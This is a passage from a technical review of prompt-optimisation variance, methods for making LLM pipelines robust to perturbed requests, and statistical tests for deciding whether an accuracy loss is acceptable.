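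Chen also tested a much simpler search, which does not analyse failures. An LLM writes each prompt from a few random training examples, and the software keeps the prompt with the best validation score. This search matched GEPA's average of 61.1% on GPT-4.1 mini with 55% fewer pipeline runs. GEPA still led by about 5 points on the LiveBench mathematics problems with both models. Each result comes from a single optimisation run, so such differences are hard to interpret without knowing how much GEPA's scores vary between runs.

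Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Does GEPA Merge Help?*, measured the variation between runs by running GEPA with up to three seeds on each of five benchmarks. The standard deviation of the test score across seeds was between 4.0 and 5.1 points on the multi-document question sets HotpotQA and MuSiQue, and between 0.2 and 3.0 points on the other three. At a typical standard deviation of about 3.5 points per benchmark, the difference between two six-benchmark averages has a standard deviation of about 2 points. GEPA's lead over MIPROv2 in the GEPA paper, 6.6 points on GPT-4.1 mini and 7.0 on Qwen3-8B, is too large for this variation to explain easily.

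The effect of Merge, an optional step that combines two prompts, is less certain. It raised GEPA's average by 1.1 points on GPT-4.1 mini and lowered it by 2.5 on Qwen3-8B, both within ordinary variation. Zhao and colleagues tried nine ways of merging, and in three cases the score fell by more than 20 points. When they reran the Qwen cases with other seeds, the results were within a few points of GEPA without Merge. The best way of merging also changed from seed to seed, so a choice based on one run per configuration would depend partly on luck.

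Other measurements of run-to-run variation differ widely. *SEPO* (2026) reports six runs of GEPA with a Llama model on tasks chosen for their high variation. On date questions, GEPA averaged 77.0% with a standard deviation of 5.0 points. The paper's own optimiser led by 0.6 points, well below that standard deviation. *ESPO* (2026) treats its leads over GEPA of 0.8 and 1.3 points on two benchmarks as ties because they are also small relative to the variation between runs.

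Workflow search can be much steadier. In *Agent-UCT* (2026), five searches produced workflows with average scores between 69.2% and 70.0%, a standard deviation of 0.28 points, while random workflows had a spread of 5.2 points. Results on code vary more. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a test of agents that make existing software run faster, found a standard deviation of 2.5 to 4.4 points between independent runs. About a third of the variance came from remeasuring the same finished programs, but that estimate is very imprecise because it is based on only three runs.

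Average gains also depend on the task and the model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip* (2026), ran six optimisers three times each on four tasks with Claude Haiku. In 49% of the 72 runs, the optimised prompt scored below a plain prompt without examples. This overall rate does not show a real difference between tasks, since on one task all six methods improved on the plain prompt, by up to 6.8 points.

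On frontier reasoning models, *Compile as Hypothesis* (2026) found no statistically significant accuracy gain from structured prompt search. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) reports a counter-example, a significant gain from GEPA on the MATH-500 problems with a DeepSeek model. The winning prompt told the model to give only the final answer, in the notation the scoring software required. Some of the gain probably came from matching this format, not from better mathematics.

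### Overstated scores from small validation sets

A single run also keeps the best of many candidates, so its final score is usually too high. In experiments with Qwen models that rewrote their own instructions, Hu and Tang compared the final score on the selection tasks with accuracy on 600 other tasks. The selection score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 selection tasks and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. With 16 validation tasks, the overstatement reached 26 points for GEPA and 7 for MIPROv2. Agrawal and colleagues had found a smaller gap between validation and test scores for GEPA than for earlier methods, but this advantage may not hold for very small validation sets.

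Chen found even larger gaps with the simple search. On IFBench, the benchmark with strict format rules, the best prompt for GPT-4.1 mini scored 96.7% in validation and 51.5% in the test. Chen describes this as a winner's curse, but luck in selection can explain only part of it. The search budget implies 20 candidates and 30 validation tasks. With a true accuracy of 51.5%, one candidate's score has a standard error of about 9 points, and the best of 20 equally good candidates would score about 17 points too high. Most of the remaining 28 points of the gap probably come from validation tasks that were easier than the test tasks or of a different kind. Zhao and colleagues found almost no correlation between validation and test scores on this benchmark.

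A longer search doesn't solve this problem. When Chen tripled the budget on the LiveBench mathematics problems, validation accuracy rose and test accuracy fell. The choice of validation tasks can matter more than their number. On AIME problems with Qwen3-8B, selecting on the first 15 validation problems gave a test score of 46.0%, compared with 55.3% for a random sample of 15 and 53.3% for all 45.

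### How this relates to stability under rewording

Users never see run-to-run variation directly, because they receive only one finished prompt. A developer can reduce the risk of a bad run by repeating the search and choosing the result that performs best on new tasks. Sensitivity to rewording, however, stays in the pipeline after release, and any user who phrases a request differently may encounter it.

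An optimiser that gives consistent results across runs doesn't necessarily produce prompts that are robust to changes in the input. It could return the same prompt in every run, and that prompt could still fail whenever a request contains a typo. A less consistent optimiser could produce five different prompts that all handle typos well. Singh didn't perturb the inputs in the arithmetic experiment, so its trade-off between average and spread doesn't estimate how much accuracy is lost by making a pipeline robust to rewording.

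The two kinds of instability can still share a cause. A prompt that depends on a few lucky examples may vary between seeds and also fail when someone rewords the task.

Run-to-run variation also makes it harder to measure the loss of accuracy that comes with robustness. If an optimiser's scores have a standard deviation of 4 points across runs, the difference between two of its runs has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2} \times 4 \approx 5.7$ points. Kolbeinsson and colleagues found a smaller average loss, of 3.7 points. A study that runs each optimiser once could easily miss such a loss, or report one where none exists.

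## Repairing inputs, pooling answers and training agents under perturbation

A developer can also make a pipeline more stable without searching for another prompt. Software can repair a request before it reaches the model, the pipeline can answer several wordings of the request and take a vote, or further training can prepare the model for noise. In recent experiments, these methods rarely lowered clean accuracy. Their main drawback was the extra model calls, waiting time or training time they required, although a bad edit, voting rule or noise level can still lower accuracy by many points.

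### Repairing the request

*POaaS* (Shim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) places a repair layer between the user and a small model of the kind that runs on a phone. The layer has three specialists, each a fine-tuned version of a small Llama model. The Cleaner corrects typos and grammar, the Paraphraser rewrites clumsy sentences, and the Fact-Adder adds up to three short facts before the request.

Simple rules decide whether to call them. They rate the request's typos, completeness, fluency and clarity from 0 to 1 and combine the ratings into a quality score:

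$$q = 1 - \max\big(\text{typo},\; [0.70 - \text{comp}]_+,\; [0.80 - \text{flu}]_+,\; [0.70 - \text{clar}]_+\big),$$

where $[z]_+$ is $z$ if $z$ is positive and zero otherwise. If $q$ is above 0.75 and the typo rating is below 0.20, the request goes to the model unchanged. Otherwise, a typo rating above 0.30 triggers the Cleaner, completeness below 0.70 the Fact-Adder, and fluency below 0.80 the Paraphraser. The software discards any edit that changes the text too much, and if no edit survives, it sends the original.

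Shim and colleagues tested this on 500 questions from each of BIG-Bench Hard, GSM8K and the multiple-choice set CommonsenseQA. They damaged the questions by deleting 5–15% of the words or replacing them with unrelated ones. The table shows average accuracy, including results for three prompt optimisers that target only accuracy.

| Model | Method | Clean | 5% deleted | 15% deleted | 5% replaced | 15% replaced |
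|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | None | 63.7 | 52.4 | 40.2 | 59.2 | 48.8 |
| | POaaS | 66.0 | 58.4 | 47.6 | 63.2 | 54.6 |
| | EvoPrompt | 59.8 | 46.8 | 32.4 | 54.6 | 41.6 |
| | OPRO | 57.5 | 44.2 | 29.2 | 52.0 | 38.4 |
| | PromptWizard | 48.8 | 35.6 | 20.4 | 42.8 | 28.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 70.1 | 58.2 | 45.6 | 65.4 | 55.2 |
| | POaaS | 71.5 | 64.0 | 52.8 | 68.6 | 59.0 |
| | EvoPrompt | 66.1 | 53.0 | 38.4 | 60.6 | 47.8 |
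| | OPRO | 63.5 | 49.8 | 34.2 | 57.4 | 43.6 |
| | PromptWizard | 54.9 | 41.2 | 25.6 | 48.4 | 33.4 |

POaaS gained 7.4 and 7.2 points when 15% of the words were missing, but its accuracy was still more than 18 points below its clean score. No repair could recover all of that loss, because a maths problem missing one of its numbers may have no answer. On clean questions, POaaS gained 2.3 and 1.4 points, or about 35 and 20 questions out of 1,500.

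The optimisers' losses are weak evidence against prompt search in general. The 3B or 8B model had to write and criticise its own prompts, and its answers could not exceed 512 tokens. PromptWizard scored 10.4% on BIG-Bench Hard with the 3B model, which is worse than guessing on many of those tasks, so its long prompts probably led to cut-off or unreadable answers.

The published rules also do not explain POaaS's gains. Deleting words creates no misspellings, so it can add at most 0.18 to the typo rating. The published penalties for the other three ratings are too small to bring $q$ below 0.75. Under these rules, most of the damaged questions should have reached the model unchanged. Either the typo patterns also match many ordinary words, or the experiments used different settings.

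### When the original request was correct

An edit can change the meaning of a correct request. Suppose the Cleaner drops "distinct" from the earlier coding request as redundant. POaaS measures an edit's drift from the original by comparing character sequences, word pairs and shared words. This deletion has a drift of about 0.085, below the Cleaner's limit of 0.15, so it would pass even though it changes which programs are correct. A separate check protects numbers and quoted text, but it would not protect "distinct". Only a guard model, which checks for dropped constraints, could still catch the mistake.

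Shim and colleagues do not report how often repair spoiled a correct answer. A net gain of 35 questions could mean that repair fixed 35 and spoiled none, or that it fixed 60 and spoiled 25. One could find out by running clean requests with and without repair and counting how many answers it fixed and how many it spoiled.

Their ablation suggests that leaving out the Fact-Adder would be safer for a developer who only wants protection from noise. The Fact-Adder supplies extra information and produced most of the gain on clean questions, but it contributes little to stability. With 10% of words deleted, the Cleaner alone gained 5.8 points on both models, which was most of the full system's gain. On clean questions, it gained only 0.2 and 0.1 points.

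On the 3B model, repair adds an average of 0.95 seconds, 1.4 model calls and 48 prompt tokens per request. The prompt optimisers ran once, for 336 to 602 seconds, so after roughly 350 to 630 requests, repair has taken more time than optimisation. But the optimised prompts were 2,840 to 4,180 tokens longer, and the model has to read those extra tokens on every request.

### Taking a vote over several wordings

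Suppose a pipeline answers five paraphrases of a request, each answer has an 80% chance of being right, and the chances are independent. If answers are simply right or wrong, the majority is right when at least three of them are:

$$10\,(0.8)^3(0.2)^2 + 5\,(0.8)^4(0.2) + (0.8)^5 \approx 0.942.$$

The vote raises accuracy from 80% to 94.2%. It can do better still when the wrong answers differ from one another, because two matching right answers then beat three different wrong ones.

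In practice, answers to different wordings of a question are not independent, since a hard question tends to stay hard in every wording. Suppose instead that the chance of a right answer is 95% on three quarters of the questions and 35% on the rest. The average is still 80%, but voting now improves accuracy very little.

| Answers per question | Easy questions | Hard questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
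| 1 | 95.0% | 35.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 99.3% | 28.2% | 81.5% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 23.5% | 80.8% |
| Very many | 100% | 0% | 75.0% |

Voting increases the probability of whichever outcome is already more likely on each question, so it helps on easy questions and hurts on hard ones. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) cites an experiment in which accuracy rose and then fell as the number of calls grew, and *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (2026) attributes that result to the mix of easy and hard questions.

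The vote still makes the pipeline more stable. In the same example, the chance that two separate attempts at a question differ in correctness falls from 18.5% with single answers to 9.2% with votes of five. Accuracy rises by only 0.8 points, so part of the added stability comes from giving wrong answers more consistently.

*Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for how many independent voters $n$ correlated ones are worth:

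$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\gamma},$$

where $\gamma$ is the correlation between two voters. It describes how much the share of right votes fluctuates. At a correlation of 0.1, even a thousand voters are worth only about ten. In the example with easy and hard questions, the correlation is 0.42 and five answers are worth 1.9. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a similar overlap among LLMs that grade other models' answers, and its best single judge did better than the panel.

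Using different models doesn't guarantee independent errors either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

### Paraphrases or repeated runs

Self-consistency, the usual form of voting, runs one prompt several times and takes the most common answer. This can correct errors only if the runs give different answers. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), a Claude model predicted how individual voters would vote, and all five runs agreed for more than 99% of voters, so repeating the prompt could correct hardly any errors.

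Paraphrases can add errors as well as variety. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) separates the two effects in models that control robots. Pooling repeated runs of the original instruction averages out the random error but keeps the systematic error. Pooling paraphrases replaces that systematic error with the average error of the paraphrases, which was larger in these tests and did not cancel out. The same could happen if a developer pools paraphrases of a carefully optimised prompt, because most of them will be worse than the original. Pooling rewordings of a user's request is less risky, since nobody has optimised its wording.

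The available measurements on reasoning come from repeated runs and show modest gains. In *Finding the Cracks* (2026), self-consistency raised one small model's accuracy from 77.4% to 80.6% on GSM8K and from 31.0% to 37.8% on a set of 500 harder mathematics problems. *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026) took 64 samples per question from Qwen3-8B, and the average score rose only from 50.0 to 52.2.

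Clean accuracy usually rises a little, so the main drawback is the extra computation. In the robot study, four paraphrases required 2.98 times as much computation as one query, even when the hardware processed them together. That is a larger relative increase than the one from ScoreFlow's workflows to RobustFlow's.

The pipeline can save some of this by stopping once three of five answers agree, because the other two cannot change the result. If the answers are independent and each has an 80% chance of being correct, it needs 3.6 answers on average to reach the same 94.2% accuracy. But it has to produce at least some of them one after another, so the user waits longer than if it produced all five at once.

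### Voting on programs

Voting on code requires comparing what the programs do, not their text. Paul and colleagues note that no general procedure can decide whether two programs are equivalent. They therefore generate test inputs from each program, run both programs on the combined set and compare the outputs.

Requiring identical outputs can put correct programs into different groups, even when they run on the same inputs. The table shows five invented programs meant to find the second-largest distinct value in a list. The request doesn't specify how to handle short lists, so the first three programs are all acceptable even though they handle them differently.

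| Program | [8, 8, 5, 3] | [4, 1] | [7] | [ ] | Agreements with the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | None | None | 8 |
| B | 5 | 1 | None | error | 10 |
| C | 5 | 1 | None | 0 | 8 |
| D | 8 | 1 | error | error | 8 |
| E | 8 | 1 | error | error | 8 |

A strict vote picks D and E because they are the only two programs whose outputs match on every input, even though both make the same mistake on the first list. *Majority Voting for Code Generation* (2026) instead counts how often each program agrees with the others on each input and picks the one with the most agreement, which here is B, the correct program.

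The choice of voting rule can matter more than the vote itself. *Semantic Voting* (2026) compared rules with 50 candidate programs per task on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with stricter tests. Voting by exact output pattern scored between 43.9% and 77.4%, depending on the model and its settings. Three rules based on running the programs scored 18 to 49 points higher and differed by no more than two points. For the "Pro" model, a single program scored 93.9%, so voting by exact output pattern among 50 programs lowered clean accuracy while using about 50 times as many generations.

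A pipeline can also use disagreement among sampled answers to determine when to spend the extra computation. *When to Vote, When to Rewrite* (2026) uses the stability of these answers to choose between voting and rewriting the question. Such a rule could catch an unclear request that contains no typos, but it requires sampling several answers first.

### Training with noise inside the model

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization*, perturb the agent's policy (the model that chooses each action) rather than the text it receives. They had noticed that agents trained by reinforcement learning can fail when a developer compresses the model to save money. Removing 20% of the internal channels in one type of layer reduced an agent's success rate on WebShop, a simulated online shop, from 57.0% to 2.3%.

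Their method, SPrPO, adds random noise to these channels during reinforcement learning. The noise multiplies a channel's value by $1 + \xi$, and the standard deviation of $\xi$ is

$$\sigma = \rho\, \hat{m}\, \hat{S}^{-\alpha/2}.$$

$\hat{S}$ measures how strongly the training objective reacts to noise in a channel, $\hat{m}$ estimates how much the latest update can improve the policy, and $\rho$ and $\alpha$ are settings. With $\alpha = 1$, a channel whose $\hat{S}$ is four times as high gets half the noise. Sensitive channels get less noise because one malformed action early in a long task can ruin the rest of the task.

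Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with three random seeds on WebShop and on ALFWorld, a text game with household tasks. The table shows the share of tasks completed.

| Condition at test time | WebShop, ordinary training | WebShop, SPrPO | ALFWorld, ordinary training | ALFWorld, SPrPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unperturbed | 57.0 | 60.0 | 87.6 | 91.9 |
| Noise in the channels ($\sigma = 0.20$) | 18.7 | 30.1 | 65.0 | 75.9 |
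| 5% of channels switched off at random | 12.2 | 20.9 | 54.6 | 64.6 |
| 20% of channels removed | 2.3 | 12.4 | 41.7 | 47.1 |
| Weights rounded to 6 bits | 45.2 | 55.7 | 87.0 | 91.2 |
| Weights rounded to 4 bits | 9.6 | 8.2 | 47.8 | 48.1 |

SPrPO did not lower success on clean tasks. Its 4.3-point gain on ALFWorld is large compared with the variation between seeds, but its 3.0-point gain on WebShop could be due to chance. The result also depends on the settings. Of five other combinations of $\rho$ and $\alpha$ on WebShop, four scored lower on clean tasks than ordinary training, by up to 8.7 points. A simpler method with equal noise in every channel scored 50.6%. If the researchers chose the final settings by these same scores, some of the WebShop gain also comes from picking settings that happened to score well.

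Each SPrPO training step took 1.7 to 1.8 times as long, but the finished agent costs no more to run. It may even cost less, because with 6-bit weights it scored 55.7% on WebShop, close to the ordinary agent's 57.0% at full precision. The experiments included no typos, paraphrases or faulty tools, so they don't show whether SPrPO helps when a user rewords a request.

### Training on noisy requests and tools

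*Learning to Act under Noise* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) introduces NoisyAgent, a training method that perturbs what the agent reads. A simulated user may be vague, change their mind or add irrelevant details. Tools may fail, or return truncated, padded or false results. The agent attempts each training task 64 times, with noise in at most half of the attempts. Training starts without noise and adds more whenever the agent's success rate under the current noise is within five points of its rate without noise.

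The table compares the average success of NoisyAgent and GSPO, the reinforcement-learning method that NoisyAgent builds on, over six kinds of customer-service and booking tasks.

| Model | Training | Clean | Noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 19.3 | 14.9 |
| | GSPO, clean tasks only | 28.6 | 22.1 |
| | NoisyAgent | 29.9 | 25.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | None | 28.7 | 21.5 |
| | GSPO, clean tasks only | 35.9 | 27.5 |
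| | NoisyAgent | 37.7 | 32.1 |

Clean success rose in all 12 combinations of model and task type, by 0.5 to 3.0 points. The individual gains are small and have no error bars, but together they make a substantial drop in clean success unlikely. The larger gain under noise may partly reflect the choice of test, since some of the same researchers built the noisy benchmark and its noise resembles the training noise.

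Too much noise in training lowered clean accuracy. On clean food-delivery tasks, Qwen3-8B scored 21.3% after training without noise, 22.3% with the full method and 14.8% with noise in every attempt. Training with noise in every attempt also led to a lower score under noise than training without it (13.3% against 16.0%). Chen and colleagues think uncontrolled noise destabilises training.

Unlike SPrPO, NoisyAgent also increases the finished agent's token use. On clean retail tasks, the 8B agent wrote about twice as many output tokens as the one trained with GSPO (3,923 against 1,982). The total rose by only about 24%, because reasoning tokens, which are more numerous, hardly changed. Under noise, the total rose by 15%, while tool calls fell from 13.7 to 11.4.

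Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRobustBench*, found no loss of accuracy on clean inputs even when every training example contained a perturbation. They trained a 3B model to call tools, using typos, paraphrases, duplicate tools and misleading tool descriptions. Misleading descriptions had also done much damage in AgentPerturb. The model scored 64.3% on clean inputs and 46.3% on perturbed ones, compared with 63.8% and 40.4% for the same model trained on clean data. The clean test has only 199 tasks, and each score has a margin of error of 6.5 points, so a loss of a few points could have gone unnoticed. The tasks are single calls with fixed text, which may explain why constant perturbation did less harm here than in NoisyAgent's long conversations.

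Even the model trained on clean data lost only 2.0 points to typos and paraphrases, so little of the gain came from handling them better. The largest improvement was with misleading tool descriptions, where the loss fell from 45.0 to 33.1 points. When a tool returned an error, which had never happened in training, the loss fell from 31.5 to 23.1 points.

Zhou and colleagues attribute this last improvement to persistence. Among the test cases with tool errors, the model trained on clean data failed to make a second call in 380, compared with about 240 for the model trained on perturbed data. The benchmark gives full credit for calling the correct tool again after any error, including a refused login. A real service would refuse the second call too, so retrying in such cases would raise the score but only add calls and delay in practice.

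## Deciding whether a loss of accuracy is acceptable

Whether a more stable pipeline is worth its lower clean accuracy depends largely on how many real requests differ from the benchmark's wording. Let $q$ be the share of requests that arrive perturbed. Compared with a pipeline optimised for accuracy alone, the stable pipeline solves $c$ points fewer of the clean requests and $g$ points more of the perturbed ones. Over all requests it gains $qg$ and loses $(1-q)c$, so it solves more of them when

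$$qg > (1-q)\,c, \quad \text{which means} \quad q > \frac{c}{c+g}.$$

If making a pipeline more stable lowers accuracy by 5 points on clean requests and raises it by 10 on perturbed ones, overall accuracy improves when more than a third of requests are perturbed. In the earlier choice among three prompts, switching from Prompt 1 to Prompt 2 lowered clean accuracy by 4 points and raised perturbed accuracy by 12. The break-even share of perturbed requests is therefore 4/16, or 0.25, the same value at which the optimiser switched prompts.

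A developer who knows what share of requests is perturbed can calculate how much accuracy on those requests must rise to offset a given loss on clean ones. In the RobustFlow ablation on MBPP, the generator trained with votes scored 4.92 points lower than the one trained on scores alone. If 20% of requests are perturbed, there are four clean requests for each perturbed one, so the gain has to be at least $4 \times 4.92 \approx 19.7$ points. At the same share, the average loss of 3.7 points in the clinical study would require a gain of 14.8 points.

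Gains of that size are possible only if the accuracy-only pipeline does badly on perturbed requests. Let $D$ be the gap between its clean and perturbed accuracy. A pipeline is rarely more accurate on perturbed requests than on clean ones, so the stable pipeline can gain at most about $D - c$, and the break-even share is at least $c/D$. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 6.5 points in Brittlebench under the worst word-level damage. With a gap that small, a loss of 4.92 points would be worthwhile only if more than three quarters of requests were as badly damaged as the benchmark's. The two figures come from different systems, but they show that stability can be worth little to a developer who uses a strong model.

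The gain should also be measured on the perturbations users actually produce, in the proportions they produce them. Suppose 15% of requests contain typos and 5% lack words, and optimising for stability gains 4 points on the first group and 12 on the second. The total gain is $0.15 \times 4 + 0.05 \times 12 = 1.2$ points. The other 80% of requests are clean, so the largest acceptable loss on them is $1.2 / 0.8 = 1.5$ points. A gain measured only on the worst paraphrase would overstate the benefit.

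*What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) makes a similar calculation for coding agents. It calculates how far the mix of software projects would have to shift before another agent took the lead, then repeats the calculation with a 2-point margin so that near-ties do not count as wins. If a developer requires a net gain of $r$ points, the break-even share rises to $(c+r)/(c+g)$. In the example with a loss of 5 points and a gain of 10, requiring a net gain of 2 points raises the break-even share from 33% to 47%. The developer could set $r$ to account for the stable pipeline's extra tokens and waiting time.

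### Errors that do unequal harm

The rule so far treats every error as equally bad. If an error does harm $h_0$ on a clean request and $h_1$ on a perturbed one, stability pays when

$$q > \frac{c\,h_0}{c\,h_0 + g\,h_1}.$$

People may make more typos when they write in a hurry, and some of these hurried requests may be urgent. In the same example, the break-even share falls from 33% to 14% if errors on perturbed requests do three times as much harm as errors on clean ones, and rises to 60% if the reverse is true.

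Harm can also depend on the kind of error. When the coding pipeline submits a program that fails its tests, a developer notices and runs it again. A wrong program that passes the tests may reach users. Suppose the second kind of error does 20 times as much harm as the first, and two pipelines produce these results on 100 clean requests:

| Pipeline | Correct | Failure caught by tests | Failure not caught | Total harm |
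|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 90 | 8 | 2 | 48 |
| Stable | 86 | 13 | 1 | 33 |

The stable pipeline is 4 points less accurate but does less harm, even when requests keep their original wording. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two file-management agents that both complete 80% of their tasks. One sometimes misnames a folder, while the other has permanently deleted shared documents.

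An average is still a poor guide to very rare, very serious errors, because a few hundred tasks are too few to estimate how often they occur. Rabanser and colleagues therefore leave safety out of their overall reliability score and treat any decline in safety as a violation of a hard constraint. Otherwise, an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would get a good average.

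### Telling a loss from noise

Both $c$ and $g$ are estimates. If the true loss is between 2 and 8 points and the true gain is between 7 and 13, the break-even share is between 13% and 53%, a range too wide for most decisions.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger set of possible tasks. For answers that are simply right or wrong, the standard error of an accuracy $p$ on $n$ tasks is

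$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The standard error is 2.6 points for an accuracy of 87% on HumanEval's 164 problems, and 5.7 points for 80% on 50 examples, the number in the clinical study. These figures cover only the uncertainty from the choice of tasks, and the optimiser's run-to-run variation adds more.

Paraphrases of one task are not independent, so Miller recommends a standard error that accounts for groups of related questions. On a reading benchmark with many questions per passage, this standard error was three times as large as the ordinary one.

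For small samples, the usual interval of 1.96 standard errors on each side is also too narrow. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports simulations in which nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions. It recommends Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, a standard alternative for proportions. The choice of interval matters most when the flip rate is near zero. If a pipeline changes none of its answers on 50 examples, the usual formula gives an interval of zero width, implying that the pipeline never changes an answer, while the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 7.1%.

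When two pipelines attempt the same problems, comparing them problem by problem is more precise than comparing their totals. The invented results below are for HumanEval.

| | Stable pipeline right | Stable pipeline wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy-only pipeline right** | 129 | 14 |
| **Accuracy-only pipeline wrong** | 6 | 15 |

The accuracy-only pipeline solves 143 of the 164 problems and the stable one solves 135, a difference of 4.9 percentage points. Both pipelines had the same outcome on 144 problems, which therefore give no evidence about which is better. The paired standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{(p_d - d^2)/n}$, where $p_d$ is the share of problems that only one pipeline solves (here 20 out of 164), $d$ is the difference in accuracy and $n$ is the number of problems. This gives 2.7 points, compared with 4.0 points if the scores are treated as independent.

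The exact McNemar test uses only those 20 problems. If the pipelines were equally good, each problem would be as likely to favour one as the other. A split at least as uneven as 14 to 6, in either direction, would occur about 12% of the time, so a loss of nearly 5 points on HumanEval could be due to chance. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) proposes a one-sided version of this test for models altered to run faster.

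Answering each question several times also helps, because it averages out the randomness in single answers. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten reduces the smallest difference that a test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. More answers cannot remove the error that comes from having few questions. Under different assumptions, including no randomness in the answers, Miller finds that detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions.

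### A margin fixed before the test

Finding no significant loss does not show that the loss is small. In the HumanEval example, the 95% interval for the loss runs from −0.4 to 10.2 points, which includes zero but also losses that few developers would accept.

A non-inferiority test checks whether the loss is smaller than a margin fixed in advance. Medical researchers use such tests for treatments that are cheaper or gentler than the standard one. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026), which tests an AI system in a similar way, describes a trial of lower doses and shorter courses of amoxicillin for children with pneumonia. The margin was 8 percentage points, and the measured difference was 0.1 points, with an interval from −3.8 to 3.9, so the trial met its criterion.

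For the HumanEval pipelines, the result would be inconclusive with a margin of 5 points, because the interval extends to 10.2. With ten times as many problems and the same proportions, the interval would run from 3.2 to 6.6. The loss would then be statistically significant, but a developer who had set a margin of 7 points could still accept it.

The break-even rule is one way to set the margin. If 20% of requests are perturbed and stability gains 10 points on them, the largest loss worth accepting on the other 80% is $0.2 \times 10 / 0.8 = 2.5$ points. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) uses a margin of 2 points because that was the smallest difference its 2,000 test items could resolve. It recommends a smaller margin where a wrong action is much worse than a review. A margin based on test size reflects the precision of the measurement, but it does not establish what loss is acceptable.

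Small margins need large tests. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, calculates the number of tasks needed for a margin $m$ when the two models are in truth equally accurate:

$$n = \left(\frac{(1.645 + 0.842)\sqrt{p_d}}{m}\right)^2.$$

Across 1,707 comparisons between compressed language models and their originals, the median $p_d$ was 12%, about the same as in the HumanEval example. At that rate, a margin of 2.5 points requires about 1,190 tasks and a margin of 5 points about 300. HumanEval's 164 problems are enough only for a margin of 6.7 points or more. If the stable pipeline is slightly worse, the test needs more tasks. The formula gives an 80% chance of success only for a one-sided test of whether a pipeline is worse. Singh presents it for a two-sided equivalence test, which has to succeed in both directions and so has only about a 60% chance.

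Singh also audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original, and none came with a numerical margin declared in advance. But several recent evaluations have used one.

| Evaluation | Margin | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when another model challenges the answers | 5 points | The trained model passed (interval for the change: −1.5 to +6.1); the base model failed (−28.8 to −13.5) |
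| Compressed code models on 542 tasks | 3 points | Clear pass at 3 billion parameters (p < 0.001); narrow failures at 1.5 and 7 billion (p = 0.051) |
| Customer-service agent with policy constraints on 15 tasks | 10 points | Four of six variants failed because their intervals were too wide |

The result on challenged answers, from *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, is the closest to a test of robustness because it compares one model with and without a disturbance. The code models come from *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) and the customer-service agent from *Stateful CARS* (2026). In *Stateful CARS*, two runs of the same configuration moved the average reward by 13.3 points in opposite directions, and the paper concludes that the test would need ten to a hundred times as many tasks. None of the three papers compares a pipeline optimised for stability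 with one optimised for accuracy, but the same test would work for that comparison.

### When consistency has value of its own

Average accuracy does not show whether the same tasks fail every time. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced a measure for this called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of $k$ attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. If a task succeeds in $s$ of $n$ runs, they estimate it as

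$$\text{pass}^k = \binom{s}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

A task that succeeds in nine of ten runs scores 20% for $k = 8$, because only 9 of the 45 ways to choose eight runs exclude the failed run.

Agents with the same average accuracy of 90% can have very different pass^8 scores. If an agent always solves the same 90% of tasks and always fails the rest, its pass^8 is also 90%. If every attempt at every task has an independent 90% chance of success, pass^8 is $0.9^8 \approx 43\%$. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) shows that causes shared between attempts, such as the difficulty of the task, can only raise pass^k above the figure for independent attempts. GPT-4o, the best model that Yao and colleagues tested, solved about 61% of retail tasks in one attempt and about 25% in all eight. If every attempt had had an independent 61% chance of success, it would have solved only about 2% in all eight,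 so its failures were partly tied to particular tasks.

The measure partly reflects sensitivity to rewording, because the simulated user words its messages differently in each τ-bench conversation. A developer can test this sensitivity more directly by running $k$ paraphrases of a request instead of repeating it $k$ times. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) applies the McNemar test to the tasks that an agent solves in every run. The same test would also show whether a gain in stability is larger than expected by chance.

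Consistency is valuable partly because it helps ensure equal treatment. Rabanser and colleagues describe an airline agent that approves the same refund request on three of five attempts and denies it on two. Two customers in the same position could then get different decisions, which could damage the airline's reputation and expose it to legal claims. Sensitivity to wording can also lead to unequal treatment. If people writing in a second language make more errors, a pipeline that is sensitive to typos may serve them worse, and its average accuracy would not show this.

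Consistency also helps with audits. Someone who reviews a disputed decision needs to reproduce it, which is harder when the sequence of steps changes between runs, even if the result is right. Failures are also easier to manage when the same tasks fail every time, because a developer can find those tasks and send them to a person. But a user whose request always fails may benefit little from this consistency.

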